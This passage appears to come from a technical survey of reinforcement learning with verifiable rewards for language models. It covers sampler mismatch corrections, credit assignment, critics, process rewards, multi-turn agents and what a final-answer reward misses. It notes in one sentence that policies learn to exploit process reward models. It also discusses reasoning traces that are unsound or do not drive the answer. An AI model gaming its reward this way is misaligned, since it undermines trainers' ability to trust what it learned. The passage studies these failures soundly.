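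where $r_v$ is the ratio for token $v$. With exact ratios this is zero. With modified ratios, or none at all, it usually isn't, and traces in the same group pass through different prefixes. Han and Hu prove that an estimate using only the group-mean baseline then includes an unwanted term, $\operatorname{Cov}_q\left(R, \sum_t \bar s(h_t)\right)$. Subtracting $\bar s(h_t)$ from each token's weighted score, which is called score centring, removes this term. It is feasible because the sum runs over the vocabulary and not over all traces. Score centring also works with a fixed baseline and a single trace per prompt, but the variance can be much higher if the baseline is badly chosen.

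Marek and Ryabinin, who introduced score centring, explain why the unwanted term can ruin a training run. Without ratios, the expected update at a prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s_t \mid h] = \mathbb{E}_q[R \mid h]\;\bar s(h) + \operatorname{Cov}_q(R,\, s_t \mid h),$$

where $s_t$ is the token's score. They call the first term drift. It contains no information about which token leads to success, and moves the policy towards the sampler in proportion to the average reward. Subtracting the group mean reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, because a promising prefix has an above-average expected reward and a prefix with a mistake has a below-average one. At temperature 0.5, the average reward is 0.94 after A and 0.06 after B, while the mean over all traces is 0.15.

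The sampler is a distorted copy of the policy, and after each update it distorts the new parameters again. The policy therefore keeps moving toward a changing target and the error accumulates, whereas imitating a fixed model would do little harm. Marek and Ryabinin tested this by slightly altering the sampler's parameters throughout training. Training was least stable with 0/1 rewards and no baseline, and most stable with group-centred rewards, as expected if drift grows with the average reward.

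Storing the sampler's full distribution for a batch of 1,024 traces of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximate the rest from the trainer's probabilities. This method made no measurable difference to the results, and training time stayed within 1% of the usual.

### How much the mismatch matters in practice

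Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with 0/1 rewards and traces of up to 32,768 tokens. The inference engine used 8-bit numbers and the trainer used 16-bit ones. With a single update per batch, REINFORCE with token-level ratios and a group-mean baseline was the most stable method, and removing the ratios made training collapse quickly. Routing replay reduced the mismatch between the engine and the trainer but brought no benefit in this setting. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless they used both clipping and routing replay.

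Marek and Ryabinin got a different result with the same base model. With an 8-bit sampler, training without correction stayed stable for 800 updates and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. Their traces were shorter, which may explain the difference, because errors add up over fewer tokens. When they also stored the model's memory of earlier tokens in a 4-bit format, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 updates, while score centring reached 52% and truncated ratios 51%. With an even coarser sampler, score centring reached 30%, truncated ratios 12% and every other method less than 5%. They deliberately made the mismatch this severe to see differences in short runs, so the large gaps don't show how much a developer with a good inference engine would gain.

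The best correction depends on the cause of the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles for 40 updates. One sampler used 8-bit numbers and received the new parameters after every update, another kept the initial parameters throughout, and a third did both. On-policy training raised accuracy on test puzzles from 8.2% to 46.5%. The off-policy runs ended as follows:

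| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler | 8-bit and outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Truncated token ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Ratios and score centring | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

The test had only 64 puzzles, so small differences mean little. Score centring fully compensates for low precision, because the numerical error stays about the same size throughout training and mainly causes drift. Delay is harder to correct because the gap between the two policies grows with every update, and any remaining bias feeds into the next update and widens the gap further. Score centring removes the drift but still uses the covariance under the old policy, which is why adding ratios helps. Even the best correction for delay recovers less than two thirds of the gain from fresh traces.

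Ratios also stop working once the two policies differ too much. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half the batch at update 11, and from then on training with truncated ratios departed from on-policy training. Li and colleagues therefore copy the current parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below that threshold, which prevented collapses in this model.

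With milder mismatch, the differences between corrections are modest. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with three runs per method:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratios | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
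| Token ratios truncated at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Token ratios masked | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Whole-trace ratios, truncated | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| More precise 16-bit format | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Cap that depends on confidence | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The last row is their own method. The same numerical disturbance changes the ratio much more for an uncertain token than for a confident one, so a fixed cap mostly affects uncertain tokens. They set the cap at $1 + 2.3(1 - p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the trainer's probability for the token. This allows a ratio of up to 2.15 for a token with probability 0.5, but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. The method has the highest average for all three models, though its lead over masking on the first two is about as large as the variation between runs.

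A badly chosen cap can do more harm than the mismatch. When Yu and colleagues capped Qwen1.5-MoE's ratios at 1.13, which affected about as many tokens as their own method did, average accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below the model's starting accuracy.

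## One reward for every token: credit assignment within a trace

REINFORCE gives every token in a trace the same weight. But a correct trace may contain a bad step that a later step corrected, and an incorrect trace may be sound until its last line. Credit assignment means working out which parts of a trace caused its success or failure. Without it, the REINFORCE gradient is still right on average when the traces come from exactly the current policy, but it is noisier.

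### What each token contributes

Let $h_t$ be the prefix before token $t$, and let its value, $V(h_t)$, be the probability that the current policy goes on to complete it correctly. Before the first token, the value is the pass rate $p$. After the last token, it is the verifier's mark $R$. A token's advantage is the change in value that it causes:

$$A_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

The software only appends the token to the text, so nothing else can change the value between the two prefixes. If we add up the advantages, all the intermediate values cancel:

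$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = V(h_{T+1}) - V(h_1) = R - p.$$

In the two-method problem, the value is 0.35 at the start, 0.8 after the model chooses A and 0.2 after it chooses B.

| Trace | Advantage of the choice | Advantage of the second step | Reward minus pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, succeeds | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| A, fails | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.35 |
| B, succeeds | −0.15 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| B, fails | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.35 |

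With the pass rate as its baseline, REINFORCE gives each of the two steps in a correct trace a weight of 0.65. If the model used method A, that weight is 0.45 for choosing A plus 0.20 for carrying it out. If it used method B, the weight is −0.15 for choosing B plus 0.80 for carrying it out. Choosing B lowered the chance of success, but the choice still gets a weight of 0.65 because B happened to succeed.

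In general, each token's weight is its own advantage plus the advantages of all the other tokens. Writing $s_t$ for the score of token $t$, its contribution to the gradient estimate is

$$(R - p)\,s_t = A_t\,s_t + \sum_{k<t} A_k\,s_t + \sum_{k>t} A_k\,s_t.$$

Both sums average to zero, for different reasons. In the first, the advantages of the earlier tokens are already fixed once we know the prefix $h_t$, and the score $s_t$ has mean zero given that prefix. In the second, $s_t$ is fixed once we know the later prefix $h_k$, and $A_k$ has mean zero because the value of a prefix is the average of the values that can follow it. Therefore

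$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-p)\,s_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[A_t\,s_t\right].$$

For example, the choice of B has a weight of 0.65 in the 20% of cases where B succeeds and −0.35 in the other 80%. These weights average −0.15, which is the true advantage of choosing B.

If we knew the true advantages and used them as weights, the variance for $u$, the logit for choosing A, would fall from 0.047 to 0.017. We would then need little more than a third as many traces for the same precision.

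The variance rises for the other two logits, from 0.006 to 0.019 for $v_A$ and from 0.029 to 0.048 for $v_B$. The second step is the last one, so there are no later tokens whose noise we could remove. Removing the earlier token's advantage only changes the baseline, from the pass rate of 0.35 to the value after the first step. For $v_A$ that value is 0.8, which is further from the best baseline of 0.2. In a long trace, however, nearly every token has thousands of later tokens whose noise we can remove.

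We can also work out how large the noise is. The advantages of different tokens are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of the reward:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[A_t^2\right] = p(1-p).$$

In the example, this is 0.0675 + 0.16 = 0.2275. For a trace of 10,000 tokens and a pass rate of one half, the average squared advantage is 0.25/10,000, so a typical advantage is about 0.005 in magnitude. But REINFORCE weights every token by 0.5 or −0.5, which is 100 times as large in magnitude.

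Hu and colleagues derive a similar result for weights based on the group mean. A token's average weight, given the prefix, differs from its advantage by $V(h_t) - p$, the sum of the earlier advantages. They show that the undiscounted REINFORCE gradient is still unbiased, but that token-level PPO-style clipping makes it biased. Clipping depends on the sign of the weight, so an error that changes the sign no longer cancels out.

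### Estimating values

PPO's second network, the critic, estimates the value of every prefix in one pass over the trace. If $\hat V$ is its estimate, the estimated advantage of a token is $\delta_t = \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t)$, with the actual reward in place of the final value. PPO then weights the token by

$$\delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, each token gets only its own estimated advantage, so the result depends entirely on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to $R - \hat V(h_t)$, which uses a separate baseline for each prefix instead of the pass rate. This stays unbiased even if the critic is wrong, but it keeps all the noise from later tokens. Even with a perfect critic, the variance for $u$ would be 0.047.

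*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that $\lambda$ must be 1 when each token is an action. With even a slightly smaller value, almost none of the final reward's signal reaches the early tokens of a long trace directly, as with discounting. A token-level critic therefore removes less noise than one might hope.

Critics can also fail to learn. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reports that Kazemnejad and colleagues, who developed VinePPO, found that value networks trained on outcome rewards give nearly constant predictions for early steps. Suppose the critic predicts 0.35 for every unfinished trace in the two-method problem. With $\lambda = 0$, the first step always gets a weight of zero, so the model never learns to prefer A. With $\lambda = 1$, the method reduces to REINFORCE with a baseline.

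A critic also takes a lot of compute because it is usually another large language model. In experiments with 14-billion-parameter models, Hu and colleagues used 16 GPUs for PPO and 8 for each method without a critic. Li and colleagues found that the critic needed a learning rate five to ten times that of the policy, and that small changes to either rate could make training fail.

VinePPO estimates values by sampling instead of using a critic. A language model can resume from any prefix, so VinePPO generates several continuations from an intermediate point and uses the share that are correct as the value estimate. The estimate is unbiased but requires generating much more text. For a trace of 100 steps, eight continuations from every step make 800 partial traces, about as much text as 400 complete ones.

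The estimates are also rough. Near a value of one half, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.25, while a typical advantage for one of 100 steps is at most about 0.05. The errors average out over many traces, and the variance of the gradient falls by a factor of about four, but sampling 400 times as many complete traces would reduce it by a factor of 400. By this rough count, branching at every step makes sense mainly when sampling takes much less compute than updates, since continuations need no gradient computation. Emadi still counts VinePPO as a success, and credits the shorter distance between each decision and the feedback on it.

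### Rewards for individual steps

Another option is to reward each step directly, which is called process feedback. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome feedback on school-level word problems and found similar accuracy on final answers. A year later, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and trained a process reward model to predict them. This model was better at picking correct solutions from many samples than a model trained on outcomes. They didn't use it for reinforcement learning, so their result is only indirect evidence that process rewards improve training.

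Human labels are expensive, and automatic ones require a lot of sampling. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that one series of process reward models for Qwen relied on about three million sampled traces and complex filtering. They also cite evidence that existing process reward models do poorly on difficult problems and that policies learn to exploit them.

It is also unclear what a process reward should measure, since a step can be correct but useless or wrong but harmless. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage function of any policy is a valid process reward. If each step earns its advantage under some fixed policy $\mu$, the total for a trace is $R - V^\mu(x)$. Because $V^\mu(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the best policy is the same as with $R$ alone.

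They also prove that rewarding steps by their value, instead of the change in value, can lead to a worse policy. For example, suppose a model has reached a prefix with a value of 0.9. If the reward for each further step is the value of the prefix it produces, ten steps of filler that leave the value at 0.9 add 9 to the total, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Rewarding the change in value (the advantage) avoids this because those filler steps get no reward.

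### Letting the model correct itself

Yang and colleagues use neither critics nor process reward models. Their method, intervention training, is meant for problems that a model almost never solves. At the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of groups had no correct trace, so they gave no gradient. The first error often came late, after the 50th step in more than 60% of incorrect traces.

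The model compares its own failed trace with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement, usually under 200 tokens long. The software keeps the replacement only if at least one of 32 continuations from it reaches the right answer. The model then trains by imitation on the part of the trace before the error and on the replacement, but not on the rest of the solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows.

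Yang and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 problems that their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts:

| Starting point | Correct traces | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Correct prefix | 0.073% | 31 |
| Correct prefix and the original wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Correct prefix and a replacement written without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |
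| Correct prefix and a replacement written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

The wrong step's advantage, as defined above, was only about −0.001 percentage points because the model was almost certain to fail anyway. Even a perfect critic would therefore have given it almost no negative credit. The replacement helped mainly because it added information from the reference solution, so intervention training is as much a way to use reference solutions as a solution to credit assignment.

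The table below shows results on four sets of competition problems after 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The first two columns give the pass rate and the next two give pass@8, all in percent.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) alone | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
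| RL with hints from reference solutions | 16.9 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 29.9 |
| Imitation of reference solutions, then RL | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Imitation of rewritten solutions, then RL | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| Interventions, then RL | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone accounts for about 12 of the nearly 14 points gained on IMO-AnswerBench, the headline result. The remaining two points amount to less than one problem, because the test used only 40 problems. Averaged over the four tests, reinforcement learning alone gains seven points and interventions add three more. The comparison with the three other ways of using reference solutions is more impressive, because all three did worse on average than reinforcement learning without references.

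Yang and colleagues suggest that training a model to imitate text it would rarely write damages its existing behavior. With an intervention, nearly all of the training text is the model's own. The method still requires a reference solution for every problem and 32 continuations to check each replacement. Only about a quarter of the roughly 4,000 problems yielded a replacement that passed the check.

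### How much harder is it to learn from outcomes?

Whether step-level feedback is worth collecting depends on how much information the outcomes already provide. Three theoretical papers give answers that at first seem to conflict.

Jia and colleagues find that outcome feedback needs at most polynomially more data than process feedback. Their main result concerns offline learning, in which the learner gets a fixed set of $n$ traces and can't sample new ones. They assume that the outcome is the sum of $H$ step rewards, each depending only on the current state and action, and that the learner has a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The learner picks the candidate whose totals best match the outcomes, fills in the missing step rewards and then uses any method designed for process feedback. Up to a logarithmic factor, this adds an error of order

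$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n}.$$

Here the coverage $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration takes some action in some state more often than the policy that collected the data. If $C$ is small, many traces pass through the same states in different combinations, so their total rewards constrain the individual rewards.

This condition is a problem for language models. If the state is all the text so far, two traces never share a state again once they differ in one token. In discussing a method for learning from preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering every state and action then essentially means covering every whole trace. $C$ is then the largest importance ratio of any whole trace, and it can grow exponentially with the length of the trace.

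In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) also study offline learning and work out the polynomial factor. Each of the $H$ step rewards lies between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one noisy label per trace, whose mean is the sum of those rewards. With good coverage, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best total takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ traces, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. When the learner sees every step reward, the corresponding lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their hardest case has one state per step and two actions, so the extra factor of $H$ comes purely from combining $H$ rewards into one label. This is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, who allow for polynomial factors.

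However, Ren and Xie prove that learning can take exponentially many traces if the outcome is 1 only when every step succeeds. The problem resembles a combination lock with $H$ dials and two positions per dial. A random guess opens it with probability $2^{-H}$, and a failure doesn't show how many dials were right. With 20 dials, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate requires more than 260,000 traces.

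This example is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which assumes that the reward is a sum of step rewards. If the state is only the number of the current dial, coverage is good, with $C$ at most 2, but the reward isn't such a sum, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the state also includes all the earlier choices, we can write the reward as a sum with a single non-zero term at the end, as in the token view of RLVR. But random guesses then reach the right final state only once in $2^H$ attempts, so $C$ is $2^H$. The number of attempts needed is exponential in $H$ under both definitions of the state.

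Emadi studies how many outcomes it takes to tell whether a particular step was good or bad. The analysis groups texts with the same meaning into abstract states and assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. It also assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta < 1$ of the evidence that distinguishes a good start from a bad one. If $\Delta^2$ measures the difference right after step $t$, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ remains in the outcome. The number of traces needed to detect the difference therefore grows like $(1/\eta)^{H-t}$. With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million traces, one can evaluate steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is about 32.

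How relevant this is to reasoning depends on whether errors fade. If a model adds 2 and 3 first in "2 + 3 × 4", later steps may carry the mistake through to the answer, in which case $\eta$ is close to 1. Emadi points out that one can always make the abstract states fine enough for the next to depend only on the current one. But finer states overlap less, which can push $\eta$ up to 1 and make the bound uninformative.

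Even where the bound applies, failing to learn about one step lowers the pass rate very little, though many such losses can add up. The evidence about a step is weak when a good and a bad version of it lead to nearly the same success rate, which means the step has a small advantage. At the 110-step limit above, the two success rates differ by at most about 0.05 percentage points if they are near one half.

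None of these results is directly a theorem about on-policy REINFORCE on a pretrained model. Two concern a fixed dataset, and the third a statistical test on traces from a fixed policy. REINFORCE collects new traces as the policy changes, and its updates only have to point in the right direction on average, without identifying which step was responsible for the outcome.

A pretrained model also starts out much better than random guessing. In an example from Emadi, a model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time solves the whole problem 37% of the time, so it has many successes to learn from. At 90% per step, it would succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts, and the combination lock would describe its situation well.

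### When tool results arrive between actions

Traces become much longer when a tool or a user responds between the model's replies. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, these traces typically run from 10 to more than 100 turns and often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one setup for fixing software bugs, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

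Such a task is no longer a single bandit choice, because each reply also affects what the model sees next. The value can now change without any action by the model. Let $E_k$ be the change in value when the $k$-th result arrives. The decomposition becomes

$$R - p = \sum_t A_t + \sum_k E_k.$$

For example, suppose a model starts with a 40% chance of success and writes a search query that raises it to 70%. The search engine then times out, the chance drops to 10%, and the model fails. The query had an advantage of +0.3, the timeout contributed −0.6 and the rest of the trace −0.1. REINFORCE gives every token the total, −0.4. The proof above also covers the new terms, because $E_k$ has mean zero given everything before the result. The tool therefore adds noise unrelated to the model's decisions, but no bias.

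Estimating values by sampling continuations also becomes harder because, as Zhang stresses, feeding the same text back to a model doesn't restore the environment. If the agent has deleted a file, the software must restore it before the agent tries a different action. Some of the relevant state may also be missing from the text. Zhang proves that it may then be impossible to determine from text, actions and outcomes alone even whether an action helped or hurt.

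*Turn-PPO* treats each reply as one action. Its critic estimates one value at the start of each turn, and all the tokens in the reply get the same advantage. This takes no more computation than token-level PPO. With far fewer steps per trace, $\lambda$ can also be below 1, and Li and colleagues found that 0.9 worked well. They tested the method on WebShop, where the model has to find and buy a suitable product, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The table gives the average reward:

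| Task and model | GRPO | PPO per token | PPO per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Both versions of PPO avoided the collapses, so the critic probably matters more for stability than the size of an action. Treating each turn as an action made little difference on WebShop but helped considerably on Sokoban. Turn-level PPO also clips whole replies and excludes many more tokens from the update, so better advantage estimates may not be the only reason for the gain.

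SeeUPO, a method by Hu and colleagues, assigns credit to turns without a critic. It treats the turns as separate agents that share one final reward, and updates them from last to first. Each update multiplies the trace's weight by the importance ratios of the later turns already updated. The first turn's update therefore reflects how the improved policy would continue, rather than the old one.

They tested SeeUPO on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, and on a benchmark of tool calls over several turns. The average success rate across the two was:

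| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 30.2% |
| PPO | 42.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| GSPO | 37.4% | 39.3% |
| SeeUPO | 53.1% | 60.8% |

These gains are large, and Hu and colleagues also prove that updating the turns in reverse order converges to the best policy. However, the proof treats the turns as separate agents, while in the model they share parameters. An update for the first turn therefore also changes the model's behavior on the later turns, which the method has just improved.

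### Separating a decision from its wording

Within a turn, much of the text may not affect the outcome at all. If the environment executes only the command "move left", it makes no difference how the model phrased the rest of its reply. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, split the score accordingly. Let $a$ be the action that the software extracts from the reply $y$. The probability of the reply is the probability of the action times the probability of this wording given the action, so

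$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, a).$$

If the reward depends only on the action, the second term has mean zero given the action, so it adds noise to the gradient estimate without changing its average. Chen and colleagues measured both terms on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a slippery grid, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The wording accounted for 71% of the mean squared length of the score when the model wrote only an answer, and 97% when it first wrote a rationale of up to 30 words.

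The split also holds for a mathematics problem if the final answer is treated as the action, but it is of little practical use there. Computing the probability of an answer would require adding up the probabilities of all the reasoning traces that could lead to it. The model also needs the reasoning to find the answer, so the reasoning is more than wording.

For tasks with a short list of possible actions, Chen and colleagues have the model read a labelled menu and choose a letter without writing any text. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this scored 78.6% on a set of science questions, compared with 75.9% for GRPO with a short rationale, and used about a tenth of the compute. With the newer Qwen3.5-2B, GRPO scored higher, 85.8% to 84.0%. On number puzzles, the menu model scored 44.4% and the text models about 31%. Most of that lead came from correcting for the model's preference for certain letters. Without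 the correction, the menu model scored 33.1%.

These comparisons change both the noise and the kind of model. A more direct test kept the same text model and averaged over its rationales when computing the gradient. This made the gradient more accurate, but the improvement from a single update did not measurably increase. A longer training run produced a small gain, but it did not recur in a replication.

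FrozenLake is small enough to calculate the true advantage of every move. For the menu model, which has no wording noise, the gradient from a batch of about 800 decisions weighted by true advantages had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to the exact gradient, where 1 means the same direction. With GRPO's weights, the similarity fell to 0.54. About 46% of decisions got no credit because the attempts in their group all succeeded or all failed, and for decisions with a clear advantage, the weight had the right sign only 52% of the time. Even so, an update with GRPO's weights gave 58% as much improvement as one with the true advantages.

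## What a final-answer reward leaves out

Better credit assignment makes the gradient of the pass rate less noisy, but it doesn't change what the pass rate measures. Every accepted trace counts the same, whether it contains a careful derivation or a lucky guess, and whether it repeats a familiar solution or tries a new one. Every rejected trace earns 0, so a confident wrong answer earns the same 0 as an admission that the model doesn't know. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts counts as a success.

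### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In the example "What is 2 + 3 × 4?", the pass rate is 0.4. A quarter of the successes come from traces that add 2 and 3 first and then answer 14 anyway. A model that always wrote this faulty solution would have a pass rate of 1.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on final answers favours sound reasoning all the same. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the reasoning in a trace is sound, meaning logically accurate and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the probability that unsound reasoning does. They assume that $\alpha > \beta$, because pretraining has taught the model some logic, and that groups are large. The pass rate is $p = \rho\alpha + (1-\rho)\beta$, and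 the average weights under GRPO are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{(1-\rho)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{-\rho(\alpha-\beta)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The first average weight is positive and the second is negative. If we treat the first step of the example as the reasoning, then $\rho = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and the weights are 0.41 and −0.41.

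These are only averages. The trace that adds first and then answers 14 gets a weight of 1.22, the same as the sound solution, so the gradient also makes 14 more likely after the wrong first step. Here $\beta$ rises, although more slowly than $\alpha$ at first, whereas Wen and colleagues expect it to fall during training. They acknowledge that $\alpha > \beta$ can fail when a pretraining bias happens to produce right answers.

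Even when the assumption holds, the theorem's conclusion that sound reasoning becomes steadily more likely doesn't always follow. Suppose that half of a model's traces are sound, and that 80% of the sound traces succeed but only half of the unsound ones do. The sound traces and the failures take thousands of different forms, but the unsound successes are all the same text, which has a probability of 0.25. If every trace has its own logit, the gradient for that logit is the trace's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the pass rate. The logit of the one common text therefore rises far more than any other, and the total probability of sound reasoning falls. A real model shares parameters between traces, so sound solutions can also reinforce one another, but the theorem doesn't establish that they will.

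To test their view, Wen and colleagues define CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k that counts a trace only if both its answer and its reasoning (its "chain of thought") are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters judged each trace's reasoning several times. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up in ordinary pass@k as $k$ increased, but the trained model stayed ahead in CoT-Pass@K at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was clearest for 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

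The result depends on the judge, which is itself a reasoning model and may approve long, explicit traces more readily than terse ones. Wen and colleagues checked only some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand, and they compared just one pair of models.

They then repeated the DAPO training and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. This share rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the pass rate on most of the easier training problems was close to 1, a substantial fraction of the traces still contained flawed reasoning. Training therefore made sound reasoning more common in this run, but a pass rate near 1 overstated how common it was.

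Sound reasoning may also have no effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked exercises, and measured two properties of its traces:

- For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. The measure is the average difference between the probability of its final answer at those points and the probability after the full reasoning. It is 0 if the reasoning makes no difference.
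- For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if it gives the same answer both times.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked better than training with reasoning by about 5 percentage points. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points better.

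This finding identifies a case where Wen and colleagues' argument no longer applies. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, sound reasoning leads to a correct answer no more often than unsound reasoning. Then $\alpha = \beta$, both average weights are zero, and the reward favors neither kind of reasoning. The finding is less relevant to problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps.

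Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both measures. The first, tested on eight tasks where both were close to 0, was to have the model imitate 64 explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency was 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and accuracy was also higher. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which generally improved both and left accuracy about the same, though the objective is then no longer the pass rate.

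### Many ways to be right

The pass-rate objective counts only the total probability of correct traces, so a model that always solves the two-method problem scores the same whether it uses method A, method B, or alternates between them. The algorithm determines which of these behaviors the model moves toward during training.

*Rate or Fate?*, which treats each type of solution as a bandit arm, calculates what GRPO does with exact gradients if every arm has its own logit. Let $y_i$ be the share of the successes that come from correct arm $i$. This share changes at a rate proportional to

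$$y_i\Big(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\Big).$$

If two correct arms have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum of the squared shares is 0.52. The first share is above this sum and grows, while the second is below it and shrinks. Eventually only the arm that was more common at the start remains, although both always receive a reward of 1. As in the example of the common faulty text, this happens because the gradient for a logit is proportional to the arm's probability. The shares of incorrect arms become more equal instead.

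The update rule causes this loss of variety, which the objective doesn't require. *Rate or Fate?* also describes an update that limits how far the probability distribution moves, rather than the logits. It multiplies the probabilities of all correct arms by the same factor, so shares of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same.

Small groups add a second cause. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update without containing a particular rare kind of correct trace. If the pass rate is $p$ and the rare kind has probability $\tau$, this happens with probability

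$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N$$

for a group of $N$ traces. With $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the result is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Groups of two often produce no update, and very large groups usually include the rare kind. Groups of eight combine frequent updates with poor coverage, and those updates can lower the probability of correct traces that the group missed, even while the pass rate rises.

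Their remedy multiplies the weights by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, which reduces updates on prompts the model already solves often. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and groups of eight, it raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% with GRPO and from 69.3% to 72.5% with DAPO.

### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

The loss of variety is behind a dispute that started with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared trained models with their base models on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k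 = 128$. Tests on programming and on questions about images showed the same pattern.

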